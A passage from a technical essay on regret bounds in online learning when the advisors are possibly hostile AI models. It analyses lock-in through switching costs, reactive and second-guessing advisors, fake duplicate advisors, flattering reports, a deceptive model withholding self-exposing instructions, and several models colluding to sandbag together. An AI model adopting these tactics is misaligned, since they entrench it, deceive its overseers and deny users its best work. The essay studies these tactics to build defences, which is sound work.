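| Regret from advice | At least 8,685 | At most 102 |
| Charges at 5 per switch | At most 318 | About 43,750 |

The proof for the dartboard assumes that each round's losses are independent of the advisor the learner is following, given the earlier losses. If the learner draws a new advisor every round, this holds even if the adversary has seen every previous choice. With the dartboard, the learner usually chose its current advisor dozens of rounds ago, so the draw is no longer secret from anyone who saw the last round. Kalai and Vempala similarly warn that an adaptive adversary could work out the random numbers chosen at the start of their lazy rule.

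A cleverer rule doesn't help against this attack, because any learner that makes S switches loses at least 9,999 − S, so its regret from advice is at least 8,749 − S. Each switch avoids one loss of 1 but adds a charge of 5, so the regret including charges is at least 8,749 + 4S, which is too high to be useful for any S. Drawing a new advisor only at the start of each block doesn't help either, because the advisor can behave well in the first round of the block and badly in the rest.

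To carry out the attack, each model only has to give bad advice while the learner is following it and good advice otherwise. The models don't need to know the learner's weights, predict a random number or communicate with each other. A model that behaves this way would also score well in any comparison that includes the recommendations the learner did not follow.

The damage is much smaller if one of the eight models is honest and never errs. Each time the learner redraws, it has at least a 1/8 chance of choosing the honest model, and it then never leaves, because that model has no losses. Before then, it follows a hostile model at most seven times on average, for about 158 losses each time, so the expected loss is at most about 1,100. An honest model that sometimes errs gives less protection, since each error may make the learner switch away.

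Hiding the learner's choices would restore the guarantee, but that is difficult when the advice has visible effects. Some learners can average the recommendations instead of following one advisor, as Geulen and colleagues' buyer can with amounts of fuel. An adversary then has no single advisor in charge to target. If the cost is convex, such a learner's regret is of order √T even against an adaptive adversary.

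An adaptive adversary, which can respond to the learner's past actions, still has some advantage over an oblivious one when the learner can change its action only a limited number of times. For these convex problems, *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) quotes best possible regret rates of √T + T/S against an oblivious adversary and √T + T/√S against an adaptive one, where T is the number of rounds and S is the number of changes allowed. With 100 changes in 10,000 rounds, these come to about 200 and 1,100, ignoring constants.

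### Advisors that make themselves hard to leave

The switching cost has been a fixed number so far, but a model may be able to raise it. It could write code that is hard for other models to follow, keep its notes in a form only it can use, or make many systems depend on one that it maintains. None of this has to increase its loss in any round. A higher switching cost makes the dartboard's regret bound much larger, even if the learner knows the new cost from the start and chooses the best η for it.

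| Cost of a switch | Best η | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 102 |
| 5 | 0.0064 | 653 |
| 50 | 0.0020 | 2,042 |
| 500 | 0.00064 | 6,450 |

At a switching cost of about 1,200, the bound reaches 10,000 and rules out nothing. Under bandit feedback, the bound for the block method reaches 10,000 at a switching cost of only about 45.

Raising the switching cost also keeps the learner with a bad advisor for longer. At a cost of 500, the best learning rate is so low that the learner takes about 1,550 rounds on average to leave a model that is always wrong, instead of 158. If the cost rises from 5 to 500 during the run and the learner does not adjust its rate, it may make up to 64 switches in expectation, at a total cost of almost 32,000.

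A model that has locked the learner in can also do harm openly. Suppose leaving the model adds 500 to the learner's total loss and 5,000 rounds remain. The model can then add up to 0.1 to the loss in every round before the learner would lose less by leaving, even if the learner knows what the model is doing and has a perfect replacement ready. If leaving added only 5, the model could add only 0.001 per round.

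The bound is meaningful only if the team can limit the switching cost in advance. It could require shared file formats and written explanations of every change, and keep the other seven models supplied with the same context. It could also reject recommendations that make a later handover harder, although judging this may be as difficult as judging the advice itself. An occasional trial handover to another model would let the team measure the actual switching cost, but each trial would add to the total.

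## Advisors who react to the learner's choices

A switching cost is the simplest loss that depends on the learner's past, because the only past choice that affects it is the one from the previous round. AI advisors can react in more complex ways, for example by working harder for a learner that follows them or by punishing one that doesn't. A learner can then do very badly and still have almost no ordinary regret, because ordinary regret doesn't account for how the advisors would have reacted to different choices.

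### Defecting against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one possible set of losses for the learner.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.2 | 1 |
| Learner defects | 0 | 0.6 |

Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects loses nothing in round 1 and 0.6 in each of the other 9,999 rounds, or about 5,999 in total. The other player defects in every round after the first, so always cooperating against those same moves would have lost about 9,999. The learner's ordinary regret is therefore zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, the other player would have too, and the learner would have lost only 2,000.

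de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, use this game to show what ordinary regret leaves out. Hedge falls into the trap quickly. If one advisor always recommends cooperating and another always recommends defecting, the defector's loss is lower by at least 0.2 in every round, whatever the other player does. With the best learning rate for two advisors, Hedge cooperates less than 1% of the time after 1,000 rounds, and the other player responds in kind.

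### Policy regret

Policy regret, the alternative mentioned at the start, has this formula:

policy regret = (learner's expected total loss) − min over advisors i of (total loss if the learner had followed i in every round)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because the ordinary comparator describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly makes different ones. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has a policy regret of about 4,000.

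They also point out that a learner can lower its ordinary regret by making every choice worse, in which case it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose the opponent responds to one choice by setting every loss in the next round to 1. A learner that keeps making this choice has almost no regret, because every alternative looks equally bad.

Unfortunately, no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that works as follows:

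1. Before the game, it finds the advisor that the learner is most likely to follow in round 1.
2. It sets every loss in round 1 to 0.
3. If the learner followed that advisor in round 1, every later loss is 1, whatever the learner does. Otherwise every later loss is 0.

With eight advisors, the learner must give at least one of them a probability of 1/8 or more of being followed in round 1. Its expected loss is therefore at least 9,999/8, or about 1,250, while following any of the other seven from the start would have lost nothing. The ordinary regret is zero, since all eight advisors have the same loss in every round. The learner has no chance to learn, because its only meaningful choice is irreversible and comes before it has any information.

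In another of their examples, the advisors target a learner that uses the standard bandit rule. Each advisor sets the loss of its advice equal to its current chance of being followed, so an advisor with a 30% chance gives advice with a loss of 0.3. The learner's expected loss in a round is then the sum of the squared probabilities. With eight advisors this is at least 1/8, so the expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 1,250.

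If the learner had instead followed one model throughout, that model's calculated chance of being followed would soon have fallen close to zero, and so would its losses. With the learning rate of 0.0072 used earlier for bandit feedback, its total loss would have been only about 19. The advisors need to know the learner's rule and its record of losses, which a model can get if it can read the code and the logs.

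### Opponents with short memories

A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent has bounded memory. An opponent has memory m if the losses in a round depend only on the learner's current choice and its previous m choices. A tit-for-tat opponent has memory 1, as does one that imposes a switching cost.

Suppose that model A's advice has a loss of 0.5 per round until the learner has followed it for 20 rounds in a row, and 0.1 after that, because A then has enough information about the code. Model B's advice always has a loss of 0.3. Hedge compares 0.5 with 0.3 and settles on B long before it completes those 20 rounds with A, so its total loss over 10,000 rounds is about 3,000. A learner that followed A from the start would lose about 1,008.

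The learner can fix this with the block method described earlier for switching costs, using blocks of τ rounds and giving the bandit rule each block's average loss as feedback. In blocks of 77 rounds, A's average loss is about 0.20, below B's 0.3. Against tit-for-tat, the learner's total loss over a block of 11 rounds is at most 3 if it cooperates and at least 6 if it defects.

If R(J) is the bandit rule's bound on ordinary regret over J rounds, Arora and colleagues prove that the policy regret is at most

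τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous advisor. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end. The table applies this formula to eight advisors, using the earlier bandit bound and the best block length for each case.

| Opponent's memory | Rounds | Block length | Bound on policy regret | Bound per round |
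|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11 | 2,830 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 77 | 7,740 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 49 | 60,800 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 | 363 | 165,400 | 0.17 |

The bound grows in proportion to T^(2/3), the same order as for switching costs, which are a special case. Even a learner with full feedback should be wary of the losses it sees for advisors it did not follow. In the example, full feedback would accurately show a loss of 0.5 for model A in every round, but it would not show how A would do after the learner had followed it for 20 rounds.

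A memory of 20 rounds makes the bound almost useless over 10,000 rounds. A learner that knows the memory length m can reduce this problem by ignoring the first m losses in each block. In a case that Arora and colleagues work out, the bound then grows with the cube root of m instead of in proportion to it. A team can also shorten its advisors' memory by starting each model afresh for every decision and withholding the logs. The effects of past choices on the code, which a model can read and react to, are much harder to erase.

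### When the two kinds of regret conflict

One might expect a learner with low policy regret to have low ordinary regret as well. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, show that this can be impossible. In their example, the losses depend on the learner's last two choices:

- If the last two choices were the same, repeating that choice has a loss of 0.5 and changing it has a loss of 0.
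- If the last two choices were different, every option has a loss of 1.

A learner that never changes advisors loses 5,000 over 10,000 rounds and has zero policy regret. Its ordinary regret is 5,000, because in each round any other advisor would have lost 0. A learner that changes advisors every round loses almost 10,000 but has almost no ordinary regret, because all the options were equally bad. The proof shows that every learner with low ordinary regret in this game must lose nearly all the time.

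The conflict disappears when two stable no-regret learners play each other, because both then also have low policy regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call a learning rule stable if changing the other side's last few moves would barely change its behaviour. Hedge and the standard bandit rule are both stable.

This result doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two Hedge learners in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting, yet neither has much policy regret, because cooperating would not have led the other to cooperate. The result also doesn't cover an AI advisor that reacts sharply to a single choice, as tit-for-tat does.

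### Following one advisor for longer and longer

The block method uses a fixed length, chosen for a known number of rounds. de Farias and Megiddo's method lets the periods grow, so that it eventually outlasts any finite memory. Stated in terms of losses, it works as follows:

1. The learner gives every advisor a starting average loss of 1 and divides time into phases.
2. In phase i, it explores with probability 1/i by picking an advisor at random. Otherwise it picks the advisor with the lowest average loss.
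3. If it is picking this advisor for the nth time, it follows the advisor for n rounds.
4. It updates the advisor's average, counting every round in which it has followed that advisor equally, and starts the next phase.

The learner judges each advisor by its average loss while following that advisor, ignoring what the others recommended in the meantime. This average therefore includes the environment's reactions. Against tit-for-tat, the average loss tends to 0.2 for the cooperating advisor and 0.6 for the defecting one, so the learner comes to cooperate.

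De Farias and Megiddo prove, without any assumptions about the opponent, that the learner's long-run average loss is no higher than each advisor's average loss while the learner was following it. To show that the learner does as well as if it had followed the best advisor from the start, they assume the opponent is "flexible", meaning that if the learner keeps following an advisor, the learner's average loss settles at a value that does not depend on what happened before.

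Tit-for-tat is flexible because it forgives after one round of cooperation. A player that defects forever after a single betrayal is inflexible, and so is an opponent that rewards a learner only if its first 20 moves match a secret password of heads and tails. An advisor might know the password, but a learner that doesn't yet know which advisor to trust has about a one in a million chance of guessing it.

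Trying more than one advisor can itself cause lasting losses. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* describes an "unfair" environment with two advisors, in which neither has any loss as long as the learner stays with its initial choice. Once the learner has tried both, as any sensible learner soon does, every later round has a loss of 1.

The method is also slow. If the learner mostly follows one advisor, 10,000 rounds contain about 140 phases, and the learner explores in only five or six of them. The chance that it has never explored a particular one of the eight models is about a half after those 10,000 rounds and still about 37% after a million. *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, which also gives the chosen advisor control for increasingly long periods, notes that the original method came with no rate of convergence.

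Long phases are dangerous if an advisor is hostile. Suppose a model gives perfect advice for its first 100 phases and harmful advice throughout the next. The harmful phase lasts 101 decisions, and the learner doesn't draw again or react until it ends. Even then, the model's average loss rises only to about 0.02. If its best rival averages 0.1, the model can give harmful advice for six phases in a row, or 621 decisions, before the learner prefers the rival.

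A hostile model can also use its time in charge to plant flaws that surface when an honest model takes over. This worsens the honest model's average, and the learner may abandon it. The unconditional guarantee still holds because it compares the learner with the advisors' actual averages, including the one the hostile model damaged.

### Feedback that depends on the action

Counting an action's effects on later feedback helps the learner to cooperate, but it can be undesirable in the advisors. In his essay on Arbital, Christiano considers an agent that receives an input, gives an output, and then receives a function that scores every possible output. A person might supply this function, and the agent's output might influence the person's judgment. He distinguishes two readings of an online guarantee:

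- **Fixed feedback:** for any fixed sequence of inputs and scoring functions, the agent does almost as well as the best comparator.
- **Responsive feedback:** for any fixed sequence of inputs and any fixed rule by which outputs determine the scoring functions, the agent does almost as well as the best comparator.

Suppose a model can describe its work in a plain report or a flattering one. The table shows how a person would score each report, depending on which one they had read. Higher scores are better.

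| | Score for the plain report | Score for the flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the plain report | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After reading the flattering report | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With responsive feedback, the flattering report earns 0.90 and the plain one earns 0.70. With fixed feedback, the plain report is better under either scoring function, just as defecting was better against either move in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the learner missed the benefits of cooperation because it ignored its influence on the other player, but here ignoring influence removes the reward for manipulating the judge.

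Christiano wrote that fixed-feedback guarantees are typically easier to obtain and seem more useful for AI control. He did not explain why they seem more useful, but the risk of manipulation is a plausible reason. A fixed-feedback guarantee removes only one incentive for a model to flatter people, so the model could still flatter them for some other purpose.

### Advisors that answer the learner's decision

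An advisor may also react within the same round by making its advice depend on what the learner is about to do. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues call such advisors second-guessing experts in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*. Their example is a commercial bank that announces its interest rate as a function of the central bank's rate before the central bank has set its own.

Suppose the learner forecasts the probability of an event, and its loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. An advisor could promise to forecast 1 if the learner's forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the outcome always matches the advisor's forecast, the advisor loses nothing, while the learner loses at least 0.25 per round, which adds up to at least 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

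The learner is safe if the advisors' forecasts change continuously with its own. For example, suppose an advisor promises to forecast 1 minus the learner's forecast. The learner can then forecast 0.5, so the advisor does too, and both have the same loss. With several advisors, the learner looks for a forecast that does at least as well as the weighted combination of their replies to it, whatever the outcome. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists.

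Chernov and colleagues prove that the learner then gets the same guarantee as with ordinary advisors. For eight advisors and squared distance, its regret is at most (ln 8)/2, or about 1.04, for any number of rounds. If an advisor's forecast can jump as the learner's forecast changes, there may be no forecast that meets the condition this guarantee requires. A learner choosing between whole software changes has no continuous range of actions, so it still needs a secret random draw.

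### Opponents that exploit the learning rule

Hedge is a public algorithm, so an opponent that knows a learner uses it can plan around it. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study an opponent with its own aims, which may differ from harming the learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could gain per round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner choose its best reply.

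Under mild conditions, the opponent can get nearly this value against any no-regret learner. Against Hedge, it can sometimes get much more. The table below adapts an example from the paper, with the learner's payoffs converted to losses between 0 and 1. The learner has three advisors, Left, Mid and Right, and the opponent chooses Top or Bottom.

| Learner follows | Opponent plays Top | Opponent plays Bottom |
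|---|---|---|
| Left | Learner loses 0.45, opponent gains 0 | Learner loses 1, opponent gains 0 |
| Mid | Learner loses 1, opponent loses 2 | Learner loses 0, opponent loses 2 |
| Right | Learner loses 0.5, opponent loses 2 | Learner loses 0.5, opponent gains 2 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner follows Right. If the opponent commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, so the opponent gains nothing. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it can at best break even. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

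But the opponent can play Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000. During the first half, Hedge learns to follow Left, and Mid accumulates a large loss. During the second half, Mid would be the perfect advisor, but Hedge keeps following Left for about 500 rounds and then moves to Right, because Mid's total loss stays above Right's until the very end. With the best learning rate for three advisors, the opponent gains about 7,850.

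The learner loses about 5,013. Mid and Right each have a total loss of 5,000, so the learner's ordinary regret is only about 13. But if it had followed Mid instead each time it chose Right, it would have lost about 2,000 less.

Swap regret measures this kind of missed improvement. The comparator may replace each advisor with another one, in every round in which the learner followed it:

swap regret = max over rules π of Σ (loss of the advisor followed − loss of the advisor that π puts in its place)

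A learner has no swap regret if its swap regret per round tends to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent's average gain against such a learner cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. In the rounds where the learner follows a given advisor, that advisor must be nearly the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. The opponent therefore gains no more in those rounds than it could by committing to that average.

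Deng and colleagues credit Blum and Mansour with a method for turning any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. With Hedge and eight advisors, it works as follows:

1. The learner runs eight copies of Hedge, one to find the best replacement for each advisor.
2. It chooses its probabilities so that they stay the same if it draws an advisor and then lets that advisor's copy draw a replacement.
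3. It charges each copy a share of the losses equal to the probability of following that copy's advisor.

Each copy has a regret of at most 102, so the swap regret is at most 816. This is eight times the ordinary bound, but only about 0.08 per decision.

Ordinary no-regret learning is enough protection if the learner has only two actions, or if the opponent's gain is exactly the learner's loss. A pure saboteur therefore cannot use this kind of steering to do better than the Stackelberg value, but a model with a different goal, such as gaining access to a system, might. Low swap regret does not help with tit-for-tat. A learner that always defects also has no swap regret, because swap regret is calculated from the opponent's moves as they were actually played.

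The same problem arises in commerce, where many online sellers use algorithms to make decisions, as Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work on auctions in which a seller earns more from a buyer that uses a rule like Hedge than it could in any single auction.

How easily an opponent can steer a learner depends on what the opponent knows about the learner's algorithm. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that an opponent cannot learn to steer a learner to the Stackelberg outcome if it knows only that the learner has no regret, and gives methods that work under further assumptions. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives an example in which the number of rounds the opponent needs to find its best commitment grows exponentially with the number of actions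 if the learner uses a rule like Hedge. The number grows only polynomially if the learner has no swap regret, even though such a learner is harder to exploit.

A good simulator removes much of this difficulty for the opponent. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), Handina, Li and colleagues show that an opponent with an accurate simulator of the learner needs only a polynomial number of interactions in many games. An AI advisor with access to the learner's code could run such a simulator. If the opponent instead relies on a prediction of the learner's payoffs, it generally cannot both do nearly as well as the best commitment when the prediction is accurate and guarantee that it has no regret when the prediction is wrong.

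### Recent guarantees for language agents

Recent work has extended policy regret to settings closer to those of AI agents. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025) gave guarantees for Markov games, in which the players' actions also change a shared state. According to *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), these results need conditions on the functions the learner uses to approximate the game.

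Li, Xu and colleagues themselves study language agents that keep the same model weights but write reusable instructions for themselves after seeing how a task went. They compare the agent with complete alternative procedures, each running from the start on its own history. An alternative cannot use an instruction merely because the real agent happened to write it. The agent's regret per task tends to zero under several conditions:

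- **Useful instructions:** whenever the agent needs a new instruction, each attempt has at least some fixed chance of producing a suitable one that the agent then checks and keeps. The number of attempts must grow, and the remaining gap in quality must shrink.
- **Fair feedback:** the scores that the agent accepts must be correct on average for each instruction, with no bias from which scores it accepts.
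- **Faithful execution:** the total effect of differences between the real agent and the idealised learner in the proof must grow more slowly than the number of tasks.
- **Long enough runs:** if the effects of earlier choices persist, the agent must follow each instruction for longer and longer runs, much as in de Farias and Megiddo's phases.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is about 0.5%, which adds about 52 to the regret bound over 10,000 tasks. If a change of instruction can affect losses by up to 5 in total and the agent follows each instruction for at most 50 tasks, the bound stays above 0.1 per task, however many tasks there are.

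They also construct a simple agent that meets all the conditions. Over 10,100 tasks, this agent has a regret of at most about 270 with an operating budget of 202 units, while an agent that never writes instructions has a regret of 10,100.

The proof assistant Lean has checked the whole chain of reasoning, so the conclusions follow from the conditions. The proof does not show that a particular agent meets those conditions, and a deceptive model could easily break the condition on useful instructions. It could write good instructions for routine tasks but never write the instruction that would expose it, and the chance of success would then be zero no matter how many attempts the team made.

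## Advisors who coordinate

Under full feedback, Hedge needs only one good advisor among the eight, even if the other seven plan every round together. The seven cannot reduce the good advisor's weight, which depends only on that advisor's own losses. However, a limit on total loss still does not prevent them from all recommending the same catastrophic action in a single round. Apart from that, coordination helps bad advisors most when the learner cannot identify the good advisor or when there isn't one.

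### Fake and duplicate advisors

A company can present one model as many advisors by running it under different names. Suppose 792 fake advisors join the original eight. The table shows the regret bounds over 10,000 rounds.

| What the learner sees | 8 advisors | 800 advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Every advisor's loss | 102 | 183 |
| Only the loss of its own action, yes-or-no questions | 288 | 517 |
| Only the loss of its own action, each advisor proposes a different one | 577 | 10,342 |

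In the last row, the learner has to try an advisor's proposals to judge them, and 10,000 rounds allow only about 12 trials each. The bound is larger than the maximum possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

Fake advisors do some harm even under full feedback. Suppose one of the eight models is always wrong and the other seven are always right. With η = 0.041, the learner follows the bad model about 3 times in expectation. If the 792 newcomers are all copies of the bad model, the learner follows bad advice 99% of the time at first and makes about 117 mistakes in total.

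The learner can avoid most of this harm by giving newcomers little weight at the start. As explained earlier, its regret against an advisor with a share w of the starting weight is at most

ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8

Suppose the original eight share 99% of the starting weight equally and the 792 newcomers share the remaining 1%. The bound against each original model stays at about 102. If a newcomer turns out to be excellent, the learner takes longer to discover it, so the bound against it is 328. Each tenfold cut in an advisor's starting weight adds about 56 to the bound, so even against a newcomer with a millionth of the weight, the bound is 390.

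The learner can even prepare for an unlimited number of newcomers by reserving half the starting weight for the original eight and giving the kth newcomer a share of 1/(2k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than the other half, however many newcomers arrive. The bound against each original model is then 119.

Starting weights help much less under bandit feedback, because the bound contains the term ηTN/2, which grows with the number of advisors N, however small their weights. Even with 99% of the starting weight on the original eight and the best learning rate, the bound on regret against them is about 5,780. A better defence is to let newcomers support only actions that one of the original eight has proposed. This leaves at most eight actions to try, and Exp4's bound is then 1,034, or 578 with the unequal starting weights.

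### Returning under a new name

A model whose losses have lowered its weight may return as a new advisor. This is very effective if the learner starts newcomers with a recorded loss of 0. For example, if each of the eight models has a total loss of 250 after 5,000 rounds, a newcomer would immediately have about 27,000 times the weight of each of them.

Giving a newcomer the average weight of the existing advisors is safer, but an advisor can still exploit it. Suppose the original eight never err, and a ninth gives bad advice every round and then changes its name. It always has a ninth of the weight, so the learner loses about 1,111 over 10,000 rounds.

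The learner does much better if it gives each newcomer a record equal to the learner's own total loss so far. Every lie the learner follows raises this total, so each new name starts with a worse record than the last. The learner then loses only about 97 to the same attack. An honest newcomer also starts behind the best existing advisors, but only by the learner's regret so far. The standard proof still works if we treat each absent advisor's losses as equal to the learner's.

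Online recommendation sites have the same problem, because sellers can create fake accounts to rate their own products. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm called the influence limiter, which works as follows:

1. The site predicts how much a user will like an item, and each new rating from someone else changes the prediction.
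2. When the user later rates the item, the site calculates how much each earlier rating improved or worsened the prediction.
3. The site limits each rater's influence on the next item so that the most harm it could do is its net contribution so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

Each account can therefore do at most c/n net damage, and n accounts controlled by one attacker can do at most c in total. For example, to limit the total damage from up to 1,000 fake accounts to 10, a site would give each new account a starting allowance of 0.01.

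Genuine raters also start with this small allowance, so the site ignores some of their useful information. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss per genuine rater is at most of order log(n/c), and that no algorithm with the same protection can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. Ignoring constants, this bound is about 4.6 for 1,000 fake accounts and 11.5 for a million. The proof uses fake raters that guess at random. A site needs many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser, and until then it must limit the influence of both.

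Therefore, no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fakes. The scheme with shares of 1/(2k(k + 1)) doesn't contradict this, because it protects only advisors that the team can place ahead of the fakes. A good advisor that arrives after a million fakes would have almost no weight.

Resnick and Sami count only the immediate damage from a rating. A false rating may also mislead the system about later items, a problem they leave open. An advisor can still earn influence on trivial decisions and use it on important ones, unless the team weights the decisions by their stakes.

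### Pooling experience when most reports may be false

A team that makes only a hundred decisions a year may never collect enough evidence to judge eight models. It could pool its evidence with other teams, but some of those teams might be fakes that praise a bad model. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a protocol for this situation that works even if most users are dishonest and coordinate with each other.

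In each round, two users can interact, and each receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ if they do. One of the two can be a passive resource, such as a film or an AI model, that is always available to interact. The comparator is the payoff the honest users would have received if they had always interacted with each other and never with anyone else. A central planner begins by letting every pair interact, then gradually raises or lowers each pair's probability of interacting as users report their payoffs.

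With N users and T rounds, the honest users' total payoff falls short of the comparator by at most order ρ(NT²)^(1/3). This bound holds for every possible group of honest users at once, so the planner does not have to identify the honest users, and groups with incompatible needs can use the same system. Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a shortfall below order ρ√(NT).

Suppose 100 teams and eight models have 10,000 interactions in total, with ρ = 1. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is at most about 2,210. If 1,000 fake teams join, this bound rises to about 4,800, and it rises further if they invent interactions among themselves, because these count towards the total. The protocol assumes that the planner can verify identities, and Christiano acknowledges that the bounds are not tight enough to discourage someone from creating many fake users. He suggests requiring each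 new user to pay a deposit that covers the damage it could do.

### Taking turns at failing

Advisors can also coordinate by taking turns giving bad advice, so that none of them gets a terrible record. Suppose that in every round the model with the lowest total loss so far gives advice with a loss of 1, and the other seven give advice with a loss of 0. A learner that always followed the model with the lowest total loss would have a total loss of 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. Hedge's total loss is about 1,272 and each model's is 1,250, so Hedge's regret is about 22.

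But in every round, seven of the eight models gave good advice, so the learner could have avoided all of the loss by following the majority. A team can add the majority's recommendation as a ninth advisor, which raises the bound from 102 to 105. In this example the ninth advisor never errs, so the learner would lose at most 105.

*Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2021) studies advisors that are each right with a fixed probability, and an adversary that can overwrite one advisor's answer per round. The adversary can pick a different advisor each round, but it does not see the learner's choice first. In one example, two advisors would always be right without interference, and a third is always wrong. Each round, the adversary picks one of the two good advisors at random and makes its answer wrong. A majority vote doesn't help here, because two of the three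 answers are wrong every round.

The learner can now do no better than guess which good advisor is still right. It makes about 5,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, although it had two perfect advisors before the adversary interfered. The luckier of the two makes about 4,960 mistakes, so the learner's regret is only about 40. On yes-or-no questions, most advisors are wrong in every round.

The paper proves that an adversary of this kind can never force regret to grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds. It also shows that the adversary's best strategy depends on how one defines regret. If the definition gives the learner some credit for doing better than the average advisor, the attack above no longer helps the adversary, because the learner is right half the time and the three advisors are right only a third of the time on average. In the long run, an adversary that wants to maximize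 this version of regret does best to make all three advisors equally accurate, which it can do only by correcting the bad one. The learner would then make no mistakes. An adversary that wants to cause mistakes would instead keep spoiling the good advisors.

### When every advisor holds back

The most damaging kind of coordination produces no regret. Suppose each of the eight models could keep its total loss to 500 over 10,000 rounds, but they all give the same mediocre advice, with a loss of 0.3 in every round. The learner and every advisor each lose 3,000, so the regret is zero. Hedge never changes a weight, and the learner can't tell from the records that better advice was possible.

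The conspiracy fails if even one model gives its best advice. That model loses only 0.05 per round, gains half the total weight within about 190 rounds, and brings the learner's total loss down to at most 602. Models therefore have a strong reason to defect if they compete for influence, but not if they all pursue the same bad outcome. Eight copies of one model might also hold back their best advice in the same situations without communicating.

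A team can protect itself by including a trusted advisor, even one weaker than the models at their best. Suppose an older program has a loss of 0.1 per decision, or 1,000 in total. With the program as a ninth advisor, the learner loses at most 1,105 instead of 3,000. If the program has half the starting weight, the limit is 1,068. The learner needs the loss that the program's recommendation would have had in each round, which is easiest to determine if the recommendation is to do nothing.

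Starting weights alone cannot bring the learner's guarantee much closer to the program's own loss. Even if the program has nearly all the starting weight, the term ηT/8 allows a regret of 51. This term grows with √T when the team chooses the best η for longer runs. A smaller η reduces it but makes the learner slower to adopt a better advisor.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm that limits regret against a chosen baseline to order (log T)² over T rounds. The learner follows Hedge with probability α and the baseline otherwise. It raises α only when the baseline has done clearly worse than the best advisor.

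For example, suppose the algorithm's current budget for Hedge's regret is 64. Leaving out small corrections, it works as follows:

1. The learner starts with α = 1/64. As long as Hedge stays within its budget, it loses at most 64 more than the baseline, so the learner loses at most 1 more.
2. If the baseline falls more than 128 behind the best advisor, Hedge must be more than 64 ahead of the baseline. The learner has therefore gained at least 1.
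3. The learner doubles α and restarts Hedge. It now risks a loss of 2, but has already gained 1. After the next doubling it risks 4 and has gained 3, and so on.
4. If Hedge exceeds its budget at any point, the learner at least doubles the budget and starts again with a small α.

The learner's net loss against the baseline is therefore small for each budget, and the number of budgets grows only with log T.

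The advantage of COMPASS-Hedge appears mainly in long runs. Ignoring constants, its bound is (ln T)², which is about 85 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 68 for a baseline with half the starting weight. For a hundred million rounds, the figures are about 340 and 6,800.

The algorithm also has regret of order √(T log N) × (log T)² against the best advisor. Ignoring constants again, this exceeds 10,000 in the running example, so ordinary Hedge may be better for exploiting a good model quickly. This guarantee assumes that the learner's past choices have only a limited total effect on later losses. Advisors that react sharply to being followed could violate that assumption, but the guarantee against the baseline does not depend on it.

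Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm on daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from 2015 to 2024, with an index fund as the baseline. The algorithm stayed close to the fund and to Nvidia, the best single stock in hindsight. Ordinary Hedge fell well behind both.

A trusted baseline limits how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't make the models do their best. If the older program loses 1,000 and all eight models agree to lose 900, the learner also loses about 900, and its regret is close to zero. As models improve, the gap between what they could do and what a trusted program can do is likely to grow, leaving them more room to hold back.

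### Competition between misaligned advisors

Some researchers hope that competition will stop AI advisors from holding back, even if none of them is honest. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can consult several AI providers, each with its own goals. In one example, a doctor's AI advisors all want patients to recover, but each also favours a different company's drugs. If every drug company has an AI in the market, these biases cancel out on average.

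The formal condition concerns how much the user and the providers value each outcome. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) provider i's utility. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

So some weighted average of the providers' goals must be close to the user's goal, although no single provider's goal has to be. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

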